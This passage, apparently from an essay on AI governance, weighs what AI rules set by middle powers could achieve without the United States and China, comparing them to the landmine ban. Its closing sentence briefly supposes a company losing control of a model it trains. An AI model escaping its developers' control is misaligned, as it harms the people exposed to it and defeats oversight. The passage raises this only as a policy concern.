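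Rules made by middle powers would not apply to training in the United States and China, models that companies used only internally, or either country's military systems. They could still protect consumers, give researchers practice in testing models, and produce tested standards that a larger agreement might adopt later. The landmine ban achieved a great deal among its members without the major powers, but each country that cleared its own minefields made its people safer immediately. A middle power cannot protect its people in the same way from a model that a company in the United States or China trains and loses control of.
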